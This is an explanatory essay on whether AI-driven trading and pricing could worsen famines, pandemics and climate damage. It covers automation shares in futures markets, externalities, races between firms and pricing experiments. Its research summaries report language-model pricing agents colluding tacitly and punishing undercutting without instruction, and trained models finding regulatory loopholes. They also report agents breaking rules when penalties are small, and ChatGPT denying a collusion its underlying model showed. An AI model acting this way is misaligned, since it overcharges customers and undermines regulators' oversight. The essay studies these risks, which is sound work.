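# Could AI-driven markets make famines, pandemics and climate damage worse?

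## What is being claimed, and how could the claim be tested?

The worry is that automated profit-seeking might make famines, pandemics and climate damage more likely or more deadly. Software now sets prices in online shops, approves loans and reorders stock for warehouses, and its owners usually use it to raise profit or cut costs. Grain, fuel, medicine and credit all pass through markets that use such software. The best-measured part of this change is algorithmic trading, in which software decides the timing, price or size of orders to buy and sell.

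### The software

The National Stock Exchange of India defines automated trading as trading in which software generates an order and sends it to the exchange once set conditions are met. High-frequency trading is the fastest form. The firm holds a position for seconds or less and profits from speed, often by repeatedly offering to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and collecting the difference. Many such firms rent space for their servers in the exchange's data centre, because a shorter cable saves time.

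Trading programs work in very different ways. In a rule-based program, a person has written a rule such as "if September wheat falls 1% below its average of the last ten minutes, buy five contracts." Anyone with the code can work out what the program will do. A machine-learning model is instead trained on years of past prices. Its builders set a target, such as predicting the next minute's price, and a training procedure adjusts thousands or millions of numerical weights until the predictions improve. The builders can test the model, but they often cannot say why it buys, because it contains no written trading rule they can read.

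An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions. Today's agents mostly run on language models, which are systems trained on huge amounts of text. A mill's owner might tell an agent to keep the mill supplied with wheat as cheaply as possible. The agent would then decide mostly for itself how to do that, by reading weather bulletins, comparing offers, drafting emails and placing orders. In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) treats these three types as successive generations and argues that they differ more in how much of the work they take over than in how clever the model is. Gong expects agents in the near term to work mainly under supervision, helping with decisions that people still make.

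### A farmer, a miller and a speculator

A farmer, for example, expects to harvest 500 tonnes of wheat in August and needs €190 a tonne to cover costs. In March, the spot price (the price for delivery now) is a poor guide to the price in August. But the farmer can use a futures contract, an agreement to buy or sell a set amount of a good at a set price on a later date. September wheat futures are trading at €220 a tonne, and the farmer sells ten contracts of 50 tonnes each.

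By harvest, wheat has dropped to €180 a tonne. The farmer sells the grain to a local merchant at that price and buys back the futures for about the same, because a contract close to its delivery date is nearly equivalent to wheat bought today. The farmer gains €40 a tonne on the futures, for a total of €220. If wheat had risen to €260, the farmer would have earned €260 on the grain and lost €40 on the futures, again ending up with €220.

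The miller has the opposite worry, that prices will rise, because the miller has promised a bakery flour at a fixed price through the autumn. The miller therefore buys futures. Both the farmer and the miller are hedgers, who trade to reduce a risk they already have. They seldom want to trade the same quantity on the same day, so a speculator, who takes on risk to profit from price changes, buys from the farmer in March and sells to the miller in May. A high-frequency firm can do much the same within a second.

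Real markets mix these roles. France's markets regulator, the AMF, found that commercial firms such as grain merchants almost always had more French wheat futures sold than bought, as expected of businesses guarding against a fall in price. Yet they reported only 62% of their positions as hedges. In Chicago wheat futures, commercial firms held 23% of open positions and financial players held the majority.

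This matters outside the exchange because merchants refer to the futures price when they quote prices for physical grain. If trading software can affect the price of bread, it most likely does so through these quotes.

### How much trading is automated

The most careful count of automated trading in commodities comes from *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (Haynes and Roberts, 2019), by two economists at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator. They used transaction records from CME, the largest American futures exchange group, to calculate the share of volume that came from automated orders.

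| Futures on | Nov 2014 – Oct 2016 | Nov 2016 – Oct 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Grains and oilseeds | 49.0% | 55.2% |
| Livestock | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| Energy | 57.5% | 66.5% |
| Metals | 54.1% | 67.6% |
| Share indices | 71.6% | 73.7% |
| Currencies | 82.7% | 84.4% |

These figures end in 2018, and the shares are probably higher today because they had been rising for years. Another CFTC (2019) report from the same month covered 30 contracts, and according to Gizmodo, livestock was the only group in which automation made up less than 70% of trades. Counting trades gives a small automated order the same weight as a large manual one, which may be why it produces higher shares than counting volume.

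Estimates for shares are less precise. The TRADE's *Beyond the Data* repeats industry figures of 60–73% of American share volume and 40–50% of European, but doesn't make clear who measured what. High-frequency trading alone makes up just over half of American volume and 24–43% of European, according to WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results*. The European range is old. It comes from a study by the EU's markets regulator of 100 stocks in May 2013, according to CMS's *ESMA* (2014), and its top figure is nearly double its bottom one because the two use different definitions of a high-frequency trader.

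Business Standard reported that algorithms accounted for roughly 54% of cash share trading by value on India's National Stock Exchange at the end of February 2025. Algorithms had dominated derivatives trading there, including commodity contracts, for most of a decade. By mid-2026, according to a summary of *NSE Market Pulse June 2026* (2026), trading through servers housed at the exchange made up a record 43.4% of cash share turnover in the financial year so far. In France, the AMF found from data for 2018 to 2025 that high-frequency traders were the main participants during the trading day, while banks did most of the trading at the close.

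Traders who account for most of a market's volume don't necessarily have most of the influence over a season's prices. Haynes and Roberts found that, for many products, automated traders typically held a position for much less than a day and often closed it within a minute, while manual traders held theirs far longer. A firm that buys wheat and sells it 40 seconds later adds to volume twice but holds no wheat afterwards. Its trading may still affect how violently the price jumps, but is less likely to explain why wheat stays expensive for six months.

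### What trading firms use AI for

Automated trading includes simple programs that are not AI in the current sense of the word. The shares above include, for example, all trading by a program that splits a pension fund's large order into small pieces.

When International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff asked trading and investment firms in 2024 how they used AI, most of the answers described an extension of the machine learning that the industry had used for about twenty years. Fund managers used it to find signals in data and balance portfolios. Banks used it to price securities, assess risk and answer customers. Firms used language models to summarise documents, help analysts write code, and turn news and central bank statements into inputs for older forecasting models. Most of the firms were uneasy about letting AI trade without human oversight. Exchange-traded funds whose portfolios were chosen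 by AI held less than $1 billion in total, a tiny amount compared with the American share market. The firms still expected AI to play a larger part in investment and trading decisions within three to five years.

AI adoption has since grown. Finance Magnates' *AMF Study Finds AI Is Now Mainstream in French Financial Markets* reported in 2026 that 90% of supervised French financial firms used AI or planned to soon, with more than half of the uses already in production. The survey was small, with 100 responses, some of them from listed companies and from law and audit firms. It also covered all kinds of AI, including client chatbots as well as trading models. The EU's regulator, ESMA, now refers to the "extended use" of AI in algorithmic trading but gives no figure.

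In agricultural trading, the consultancy McKinsey found that firms investing heavily in predictive analytics and better-run supply chains were already seeing significant financial gains. FarmingUK's *AI and volatility set to reshape global agriculture trading, analysis warns* reports that McKinsey expects agents to raise productivity in booking, reconciling and settling trades by 30–60% within two to four years. McKinsey sells advice on such projects, so the percentages deserve some caution. It matters more here that these tasks are clerical. An agent that buys and hoards wheat on its own judgement is a possibility to consider, but these surveys contain no evidence that such agents are already common.

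### The size of the harms

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a scale that UN agencies, governments and aid organisations share, uses the term "famine" only for its highest class, Phase 5. An area is in famine when at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished, and hunger, or hunger together with disease, kills at least two people in every 10,000 each day. In a district of one million people, that death rate would be 200 a day. Many people can die of hunger in places that never meet all three conditions, so the absence of a famine declaration does not prove that a price rise did no harm.

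Pandemic deaths have two common measures. Confirmed deaths are those that doctors or laboratories attribute to the disease. Excess deaths are all deaths above the number expected from earlier years, so they include people whose disease was never diagnosed and people who died because hospitals were full. For 2020 and 2021, the World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths, while countries had reported about 5.4 million deaths from COVID-19.

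Climate damage is harder to count because death records don't show which deaths climate change caused. Researchers compare the world as it is with a modelled world that has lower emissions, and attribute the difference in heat deaths, lost harvests or flooded homes to the extra warming. Economists also estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the money value of all the future damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. This estimate depends heavily on how much weight they give to people who will live a century from now. To attribute climate damage to trading software, researchers would first have to show that the software increased emissions.

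### Three claims of rising strength

The mildest claim is one of amplification, meaning that automation makes the harm from an existing disaster larger, longer or more likely than it would have been under the same conditions without automation. For example, when a drought has cut the harvest and prices are rising, trading programs could push prices higher or keep them high for longer. Because amplification requires only a difference in degree, ordinary market data can in principle confirm or refute it.

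A stronger claim is that automation can start a disaster even when harvests are normal and no new virus is spreading. In this scenario, some interaction between programs sets off a crash or a price spike that ends in mass deaths. The shock would have to come entirely from the software and last long enough for people to run out of food, money or medicine, which rules out a spike that reverses in twenty minutes.

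The strongest claim is that an automated economy itself becomes the disaster, without any single crash or shortage. In this scenario, companies run largely by AI trade more and more with one another, and output and profits grow. Land, energy and goods go to whoever pays most, and people whose labour no longer earns much are outbid. No economy has reached that state, so the evidence consists of arguments, models and small experiments, which justify less confidence than a record of actual prices would.

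Proving amplification would not establish either of the stronger claims. For example, a flash crash in shares shows that programs can move prices very fast, but that by itself is no reason to think they can cause a famine.

### From the algorithm to the victim

Each of these claims describes a chain of causes, and each link can be tested separately. For food, a trading program might affect the futures price, which might then affect the price of grain at a port, the price of bread in a distant city, what a poor family can buy, and finally illness and death. Every link needs its own evidence and an estimate of the size of the effect, because "futures prices affect food prices" could be true whether the effect is negligible or catastrophic.

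The last part of the test is to compare AI-driven markets with markets where people pursue the same profits. People made money from hunger long before computers existed. Ann Berg, a former director of the Chicago Board of Trade, describes this history in a chapter of Prakash (2011), *Safeguarding food security in volatile global markets*. Athens tried a group of grain merchants in 386 BC for hoarding and collusion, a capital crime. In 1556, with harvests poor and prices rising, Amsterdam's sheriff accused German and Flemish merchants of a "great evil". Profiteering in a modern crisis is therefore weak evidence against software unless the software made it faster, larger or harder to stop, or removed a person who might have refused. Profit-seeking can also harm people outside the trade, which economists call an externality, whether a person or a program places the order.

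The size of each effect matters, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose wheat futures rise by 20% for three months, and human traders alone would have pushed them up by 15%, so automation accounts for five percentage points. Suppose also that the rise affects an importing country of ten million people, where 500 people die on a normal day.

| Link | Invented assumption | Whole rise | Automation's part |
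|---|---|---|---|
| Futures price | People alone would cause 15 of the 20 points | 20% | 5 points |
| Grain price at the port | Moves by 80% of the futures change | 16% | 4 points |
| Price of bread in the city | Moves by 40% of the port change | 6.4% | 1.6 points |
| Loss of a family's buying power | Bread takes 30% of its budget | 1.9% | 0.5 points |
| Extra deaths per day | Deaths rise 1% for each 1% of buying power lost | about 10 | about 2 |

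Automation accounts for about 220 deaths over ninety days. That would be a grave harm, but far short of a famine, which in a country of this size would mean at least 2,000 deaths a day.

A link in the chain can also amplify automation's effect. Suppose the governments of exporting countries ban grain sales once futures have risen by 18%, and the port price then jumps by 40%. Human traders alone would have raised futures by 15%, with no ban and a port price rise of only 12%. Automation adds five points, which takes the rise in futures to 20% and triggers the ban, so it now accounts for 28 points of the port price rise instead of four. If the later links stay the same, the death toll from automation is seven times as high, at about 1,500. If human traders had pushed futures past 18% by themselves, the ban would have come anyway, and automation would have caused very little of the extra harm.

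## Why would competition push firms towards harm that none of them wants?

The traders in these examples neither make nor lose money from the deaths that eventually result, so a firm that looks only at its profit has no reason to prevent them. Competition can make this worse, because a firm that pays to prevent harm may lose business to one that doesn't.

### Costs that fall on other people

The economist James Miller explains externalities with a bakery in *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay on why even a believer in free markets might fear what markets do with AI. A baker who makes tastier or cheaper bread earns more, and the customers eat better. Adam Smith called this the "invisible hand": people serve others by pursuing their own gain. But if the bakery is noisy, the neighbours lose sleep, and this loss is an externality because the price of the bread doesn't include it. A bakery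 that pays for quieter machines has to charge more. Even if all the customers would prefer a quieter street, most buy a noisy competitor's cheaper loaf, because one purchase makes almost no difference to the noise.

Neighbours can often solve this themselves. Suppose the noise does €300 of harm a month and quieter machines cost €200. The neighbours could pay the baker €250 a month to use them, and each side would be €50 a month better off. Economists call this Coasean bargaining, after Ronald Coase. It works when everyone knows who holds which rights and when negotiating takes little time and money.

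Miller then considers harder versions of the problem. Smoke over a whole city affects too many people for the baker to bargain with each of them, but a city government can measure and limit it. Pollution that crosses borders requires governments to agree. If the damage comes decades later, as with carbon emissions, politicians have little reason to act now. The problem is hardest when people also disagree about whether there is any damage, and Miller puts the risk of human extinction from AI in this category. A rise in bread prices caused by trading software on another continent would share some of these features, because the people paying more would live under a different government from the traders, and it would be hard to prove what raised the price.

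### Two firms and one safeguard

Sometimes firms take risks that threaten their own business too. Suppose two grain-trading firms buy wheat with software, and each pays employees to check the largest orders before they go out. Without the cost of these checks, each firm would earn €10 million a year. The checks cost €2 million. A firm that drops them can trade faster, and takes €3 million of business from a rival that keeps them. But each unchecked program also makes a market breakdown more likely, and that extra risk costs each of the two firms €3 million a year on average. These invented numbers give the following profits, in millions of euros:

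| | Firm B keeps the checks | Firm B drops the checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps the checks** | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 2, B earns 10 |
| **Firm A drops the checks** | A earns 10, B earns 2 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

Each firm earns €2 million more by dropping the checks, whatever the other does. So both drop them and earn €4 million each, when they could have earned €8 million each by keeping them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms would welcome a law that made the checks compulsory.

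The firms would not welcome the law if the breakdown hurt only other people. Without the added risk to themselves, two firms that both dropped the checks would earn €10 million each instead of €8 million, so both would have a reason to lobby against the law. Hunger in a distant importing country mostly hurts other people, even if neither firm wants it.

Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors apply the logic of the race to AI in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They argue that companies with strict safety procedures will be slower than their rivals, so even companies that want to be careful will be drawn into the race. Their examples come from older industries. Ford sold the Pinto after calculating that it would cost $11 a car to fix a fuel tank that could explode in a crash. Boeing hurried out the 737 Max to compete with Airbus, and two crashes killed 346 people. These cases show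 that competition can contribute to deadly decisions without AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors chose them because they were disasters, so they can't show how often competition has this effect.

Hendrycks and his co-authors also argue that competition selects for harmful software even if nobody sets out to build it. Companies copy the AI systems that earn the most. A system that never breaks the law has fewer options than one that merely avoids getting caught, so it will earn less wherever breaking the law is profitable and hard to detect. Over time, more companies will use the less restricted system. This argument depends on buyers being unable or unwilling to screen out such systems, and on enough crimes remaining profitable to make a difference. Many experts share the general worry. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one gave the opinion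 that competition would push firms to release models even when they understood that great harm was probable.

### Can firms stop racing by themselves?

In the example, each firm has two separate incentives to drop the checks. It can take €3 million of business from its rival (the prize), and €3 million of the risk it creates falls on that rival (the externality). Removing either incentive would be enough to make both firms keep the checks.

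*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the same two forces in a model of three AI companies. The companies race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Left to compete, they take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a common rule that sets the same pace for all, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. Averaging over the two orders of removing the forces, Gan attributes 65% of this difference in risk to the prize. If only one company slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, so most of the benefit depends on a rule for everyone. Gan takes the inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as illustrations. The model shows how the incentives interact, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a catastrophe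 is.

Firms may restrain themselves if the danger to them is large enough. If each unchecked program in the example cost each firm €6 million instead of €3 million, dropping the checks would lose money whatever the rival did. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a model where two firms can change speed at any time and safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both race if the risk is low, but if it is high, the leader eventually pauses to let safety research catch up, even without government orders. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

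*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, a catastrophe harms every competitor equally, so the harm, however large, does not affect each one's decision about whether to wait. The disagreement is about whether one firm's restraint lowers the risk. If a rival would cause the same disaster anyway, a firm that holds back only loses business.

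Neither model gives much reason to expect firms to avoid causing famines. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model hold back because a disaster would destroy them, but a grain trader can stay in business through a famine in another country.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) also offers some evidence. Pairs of participants raced for money, repeatedly choosing between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves paid more immediately, but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that cautious people would play more safely in general, but the results supported neither prediction. When the researchers then looked for other patterns,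 they found that people were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was less consistent. These patterns need to be confirmed in a new experiment, and the players were endangering themselves rather than outsiders.

Miller suggests letting AI companies collude, because a cartel without rivals could slow down. Miller admits that this would mean higher profits and less innovation, and could leave the companies dangerously powerful. One reader replied that each company would have a strong incentive to break the agreement, and that governments had failed to agree not to build nuclear weapons. Another questioned Miller's claim that people in the industry can't change its course. An employee who quits makes little difference because the company will replace them, but a chief executive who fears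 a disaster can move the company's money elsewhere. In the two-firm example, an executive who kept the checks would give up €2 million a year, so the outcome would depend on how long the owners accepted this.

### When a harmful option is worth taking

Whether or not it has a close rival, a firm that cares only about profit will take a harmful option when

gain − cost of finding the option > expected penalty.

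The expected penalty is the chance that someone catches the firm multiplied by what the firm would then pay. Harm to other people enters the rule only through the penalty.

Suppose a food importer could gain €10,000 by using a gap in a safety regulation, but doing so would cause €50,000 of harm to other people. Inspectors catch one such case in 25 and make the firm pay for the whole harm, so the expected penalty is €2,000. If lawyers would charge €12,000 to find the gap, the search costs more than the gap is worth, and the firm leaves it alone. If software can find it for €500, the firm gains €9,500 before any penalty and €7,500 on average after it, so it uses the gap, even though its motives, the law and the harm are unchanged. To deter the firm again, inspectors would have to catch more than 19% of cases, or the penalty would have to rise above €237,500.

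In 1968, Gary Becker proposed that people decide whether to break a law by weighing the expected penalty against the gain. But *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) points out that many people obey a law because they respect the authority behind it. A fine can even increase the behaviour it is meant to discourage. When a daycare centre began to fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they saw the fine as a price. The same paper found that some AI purchasing agents also broke a rule more often once they knew that the fine was small and unlikely.

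Software can do worse than the rule predicts if its builders leave out the penalty. In *An Unethical Optimization Principle*, Beale, Battey and colleagues (2019) consider a program that searches many strategies for the one with the highest return. They call a strategy unethical if it could lead to fines or boycotts if discovered. The program's estimates leave out these future costs, so unethical strategies look more profitable than they are and tend to rank near the top. For example, if 5% of the strategies are unethical and the search multiplies the odds of picking one by ten, the program picks an unethical strategy about 35% of the time.

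How much the odds increase depends on how often extreme returns occur. If they are very rare, an unethical choice becomes almost certain as the list of strategies grows. If they are common, luck plays a larger part in which strategy comes top, and the increase levels off. In one such case, the odds rise only 1.4-fold when unethical strategies have returns 5% more variable than the others, but 17-fold when the returns are 50% more variable. If the builders can recognise the unethical strategies, they can avoid the problem by removing them or by subtracting a realistic penalty from each return.

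### What automation could change

The most direct evidence concerns the cost of finding harmful options. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested language models on 36 known American tax schemes. Working out each scheme in enough detail for the test took at least nine hours of expert work, and many such experts charge over $1,000 an hour. One model invented what appears to be a new scheme that works. The models were otherwise "generally mediocre", and none produced workable schemes consistently, but they are now more than a year old.

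In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested a model on 32 sets of real rules whose loopholes governments or other institutions had since closed. The researchers reopened the loopholes and trained the model by rewarding plans that scored well in a simulation. Nobody told the model to look for loopholes, yet it found 61% of them. Without this training, the same model found 54% when the researchers sampled many plans from it, so it already had most of the ability. The setting was artificial, an AI system judged the answers, and the model may have read about some of these loopholes in its original training data. The result still suggests that a firm's AI system could find a loophole without anyone at the firm asking for one.

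Regulators can use the same tools. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a prototype that shows lawmakers loopholes, but it needs the law in computer-readable form, and language models were not yet good enough at translating it. Such translation also has a drawback, because *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) finds, in a simulation with invented data, that firms move closer to the legal limit when rules are easier to compute. Redesigning the rules to resist this reduced the harm, but the share of strategies at the edge of the law fell only from 87% to 80%.

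Speed and scale change the rule in simpler ways. A program that acts in seconds can repeat a harmful trade many times before a regulator notices the first one. Automated traders act that fast, but speed also lets a firm cancel a mistaken order sooner. Scale lets a firm spread the cost of searching. If the importer could use the same gap in five countries, it would gain €50,000 against expected penalties of €10,000, and even the €12,000 search by lawyers would be profitable. These figures illustrate the argument but are not evidence for it, and large firms could already spread costs this way before they had software.

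The total harm could be much larger if firms make similar decisions. If 40 importers use the same model and it finds the same gap for all of them, €50,000 of harm per firm becomes €2 million. The harm could be even greater in a market, because 40 firms all trying to buy the same wheat will also push up its price. Firms' decisions are more alike when more of them use the same model. Okamoto and his co-authors found that twelve models facing the same regulation obeyed it between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time, so firms with different models would often act differently.

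Automation might also remove employees who would have refused an order or reported it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007), a study of large American companies, found that employees revealed 19% of fraud cases, more than industry regulators (16%), auditors (14%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator (6%). A company that replaces its purchasing department with software therefore loses some of the people most likely to expose its wrongdoing, though this doesn't mean that 19% of frauds would stay hidden.

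The managers who remain may also find it easier to cheat. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, found that people asked for more cheating when they could get a machine to cheat without telling it exactly what to do. But people use human intermediaries in this way too. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment in which people who could choose someone to give away money for them tended to pick those who gave least. In the paper's own experiment, delegating to software made people more cooperative in a game where the whole group shares a risk. So the effect of delegation seems to depend on the task.

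### How markets can prevent harm

A defender of markets could accept this arithmetic and still expect automation to do more good than harm. Cheap search finds useful options as well as harmful ones, such as a better shipping route or a way to waste less flour that might once have cost too much to look for. Most ways of making money in a working market require giving customers something they want, and competition forces other firms to copy the improvement. Competition can also protect safeguards. If checking large orders prevents expensive mistakes, or if customers prefer a firm that does it, a firm that drops its checks will lose money. This holds when the firm itself pays for the waste or the mistake, or when buyers can see the difference.

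Some critics of large technology companies think there is too little competition rather than too much. The Conversation's *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money* (2024) argues that dominant platforms first used their algorithms to serve customers and later to extract money from them. It reports that the most-clicked sponsored products on Amazon were 17% more expensive on average, and ranked 33% lower by Amazon's own measures of quality, price and popularity. Amazon replied that the research misrepresented limited data. More competition could help in a case like this, because customers who get a bad deal can leave. It does much less for people who were never customers, and in Gan's model each company races harder when it has more competitors.

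Markets also move goods to places where they are scarce. Suppose wheat costs €200 a tonne in one port and €260 in another, where the harvest has failed, and shipping costs €30. A trader who buys in the first port and sells in the second makes €30 a tonne. This is called arbitrage. As more traders do it, the price in the second port falls until the gap only covers the shipping. Traders can do the same over time by storing grain before a shortage, which raises the price now but leaves more to eat later. Software that detects a price gap or a failing harvest sooner could save lives. For this to work, borders and roads must be open, traders must compete and their forecasts must be roughly right. Hungry people must also have money. If a drought has destroyed their wages as well as their crops, they can't bid up the price, and traders have no reason to send them grain.

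Reputation and liability give firms reasons to avoid harm even when nobody is inspecting them. If courts made the importer pay the full €50,000 every time, the importer would leave the gap alone, however little it cost to find. Penalties can be very large, but they don't always prevent harm. Western banks committed misconduct that led to $276 billion in penalties, according to Beale and his co-authors, and a jury held Ford liable for the Pinto only after people had burned to death. Liability works best when victims know who harmed them, can prove it and can reach a court with power over the firm. A family that pays more for bread because of trades on a foreign exchange can't do any of this. Reputation also depends on someone exposing the harm, and Dyck and colleagues concluded in the 2010 version of their study that people generally gain little in reputation by exposing fraud, with journalists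 the main exception.

Automated decisions may be easier to investigate than human ones. A trader can deny having meant to mislead anyone, but a program can record every order, when it was sent and the data behind it, and an investigator may be able to rerun the program. When AI purchasing agents broke the rule in the tests by Okamoto and his co-authors, 96% of the violations came with written reasoning that mentioned the rule. Such records could raise the chance of catching a firm, and so the expected penalty, enough to cancel out the effect of cheaper search. This will happen only if the law requires firms to keep the records and regulators have the staff to read them.

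## What do AI systems do when they are told to make money?

Researchers can test some of these arguments directly by giving software a product to price or a shop to run, telling it to earn as much as possible, and recording what it does. Many of the experiments concern prices because overcharging is easy to measure.

### How two programs can learn to keep prices high

Suppose a village has two shops that sell the same flour, and each lets a program choose a high or a low price every week. If both charge the high price, each earns €100 a week. If both charge the low price, each earns €60. If only one charges the low price, it takes most of the customers and earns €120, while the other earns €20. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so competition should push both shops to the low price. The owners could avoid this by secretly agreeing to charge the high price, but that would be an illegal cartel.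 In algorithmic collusion, pricing programs keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement between people.

Economists have often studied this with Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with a score for each price in each situation, and here the situation is what the two shops charged last week. After each week, the program moves the score of the price it chose a little way towards

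profit this week + 0.9 × best score available next week.

The 0.9 makes later profits count slightly less than immediate ones. At first the program picks many prices at random to fill in the table. Later it mostly picks the price with the highest score.

Suppose both programs have learned by trial and error to charge the high price if the two shops charged the same last week, and the low price if one undercut the other. If both shops always charge the high price, each earns €100 a week, which gives a score of 1,000. A program that cuts its price earns €120 that week, €60 the next week, when both prices are low, and €100 a week after that. Its score is 120 + 0.9 × 60 + 0.81 × 1,000 = 984, so it learns not to cut. If the other shop had kept charging the high price, cutting would have scored at least 120 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 1,020. The other shop's low price therefore punishes the cut, although its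 program contains only a table of scores. The program charges the low price that week because this earns €60 when the competitor's price is also low, while the high price would earn only €20.

Two Q-learning programs could settle on this habit or end up at the low price. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed in 2020 that collusion can emerge in a simulated market. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) summarises the result. With enough time to learn, the programs kept prices above the competitive level, and they responded to a price cut by lowering their own prices, then raising them again over several rounds.

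Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that speculative trading programs using Q-learning can also sustain profits above the competitive level. In a futures market, the extra profit would have to come from the traders on the other side, who include farmers and millers trying to reduce their risks. Gary Gensler raised a similar concern about AI in trading when he chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

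### Does this happen outside simulations?

Critics reply that Q-learning needs a long and costly training period, and that competitors can easily exploit the programs once in use. Calvano and his co-authors acknowledged such limits. A program that needed 100,000 rounds of practice and changed its price every hour would take more than eleven years to learn, during which its owner would lose money on random prices. *Institutional AI* (2026), which reviews this research, notes that the stability of high prices also depends on the programs seeing each other's prices and reacting in time. A shop that gives its customers secret discounts can undercut its competitor without being punished.

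The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2024. Pricing software had become widely available, but no public record showed which stations used it, so the researchers inferred this from sudden changes in how stations set prices. After apparent adoption, profit margins rose at stations with nearby competitors. Where only two stations competed, margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. If the software had only helped a station understand its customers, one station's adoption should have been enough. The pattern therefore suggests weaker competition, though it doesn't show what the programs had learned.

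The share of pricing jobs that involve AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010, according to research that Fish and colleagues cite. Firms that adopted AI pricing also increased their markups faster than other firms. This could reflect collusion, but a firm can also raise its markup by working out which customers will pay more and charging them higher prices.

### Language models that set prices

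Language models could remove the need for long training, because firms can buy them already trained. Fish and colleagues tested this in the simulated market that Calvano's team had used. Two firms each let a language model set the price of a product for 300 rounds. Each model saw both firms' past prices and its own firm's sales and profits, and wrote plans for the next round. The models couldn't send each other messages. The researchers told them to maximise long-run profit and never suggested colluding, punishing a competitor or avoiding a price war.

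The researchers tested two versions of the instructions on GPT-4, a model from 2023, running each version 21 times. One version repeated that the model shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability. The other mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. In this market, ordinary competition leads to a price of 1.47, and a single owner of both firms would charge 1.92. Models reminded about undercutting charged an average of 1.69 in the last 50 rounds, or 15% above the competitive price. Models reminded about profitability charged much more, sometimes above the single-owner price of 1.92.

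In February 2026 the team repeated the profitability version with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's main model. It charged 1.79 on average, 22% above the competitive price. In a related paper, the team also found this tendency, to varying degrees, in models from Anthropic and Google.

Fish and colleagues also investigated why the prices stayed high. The models often wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war, but a model's written reasons are not always the real causes of its choices. So the researchers returned a simulation to an earlier round, replaced the model's plan with one from another run containing a warning against price wars, and resumed the simulation. The model then charged substantially more. Prices also followed a pattern of reward and punishment. When one firm cut its price, the other charged less for several rounds.

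Prices remained high even when demand varied at random, when one firm's product was better, and when the researchers told the models to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should favor price cuts. But when a model with the profitability reminder competed against one with the undercutting reminder, the second charged less and earned more. Firms that notice this may switch to the undercutting reminder. That would lower prices but might not make them competitive, because two models with that reminder still charged 15% more than the competitive price.

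The same thing can happen when models buy. In another experiment, two models repeatedly bid for an item worth the same to both, and competition should have made them bid its full value. Each earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value when their instructions emphasised that lower bids mean higher profits, but only 0.6% when the instructions emphasised that higher bids win more often. If two grain merchants used such models to bid for a farmer's harvest, the farmer could get less for it.

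If the price of bread rose 22%, a family that spends 30% of its budget on bread would lose 6.6% of its buying power, over three times the loss in the earlier example of a rise in wheat futures. But the 22% figure comes from a market with two sellers and a simple formula for demand, and a real town may have many bakeries. People can also keep prices high without AI. Fish and colleagues cite a study in which managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while others were more inclined to undercut rivals and got into more price wars. So better software might set prices much as a good human manager would, and the harm would come from giving every shop that skill.

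Models can also collude without fixing a price. *Institutional AI* describes an experiment in which firms run by language models divided up a market by specialising in different goods, although they couldn't communicate directly.

### What the law can do

Competition law mainly targets agreements between competitors. A shop that watches and responds to a competitor's price hasn't agreed to anything, so prosecutors have little basis for a case when programs learn to collude by themselves. The programs' owners may not know about the collusion. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude with others, it said no, although the underlying model did so in the experiments. Banning instructions to collude would not help, because none of the instructions in the experiments mentioned collusion.

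American prosecutors have started to put pressure on firms anyway. In May 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior official for criminal enforcement at the Justice Department, said that a company has no serious compliance programme "if no one understands how its pricing technology actually works". He was warning firms that they can't escape responsibility by blaming a model, but his speech doesn't make high prices illegal where firms haven't agreed on them with each other.

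### Models that learn to mislead

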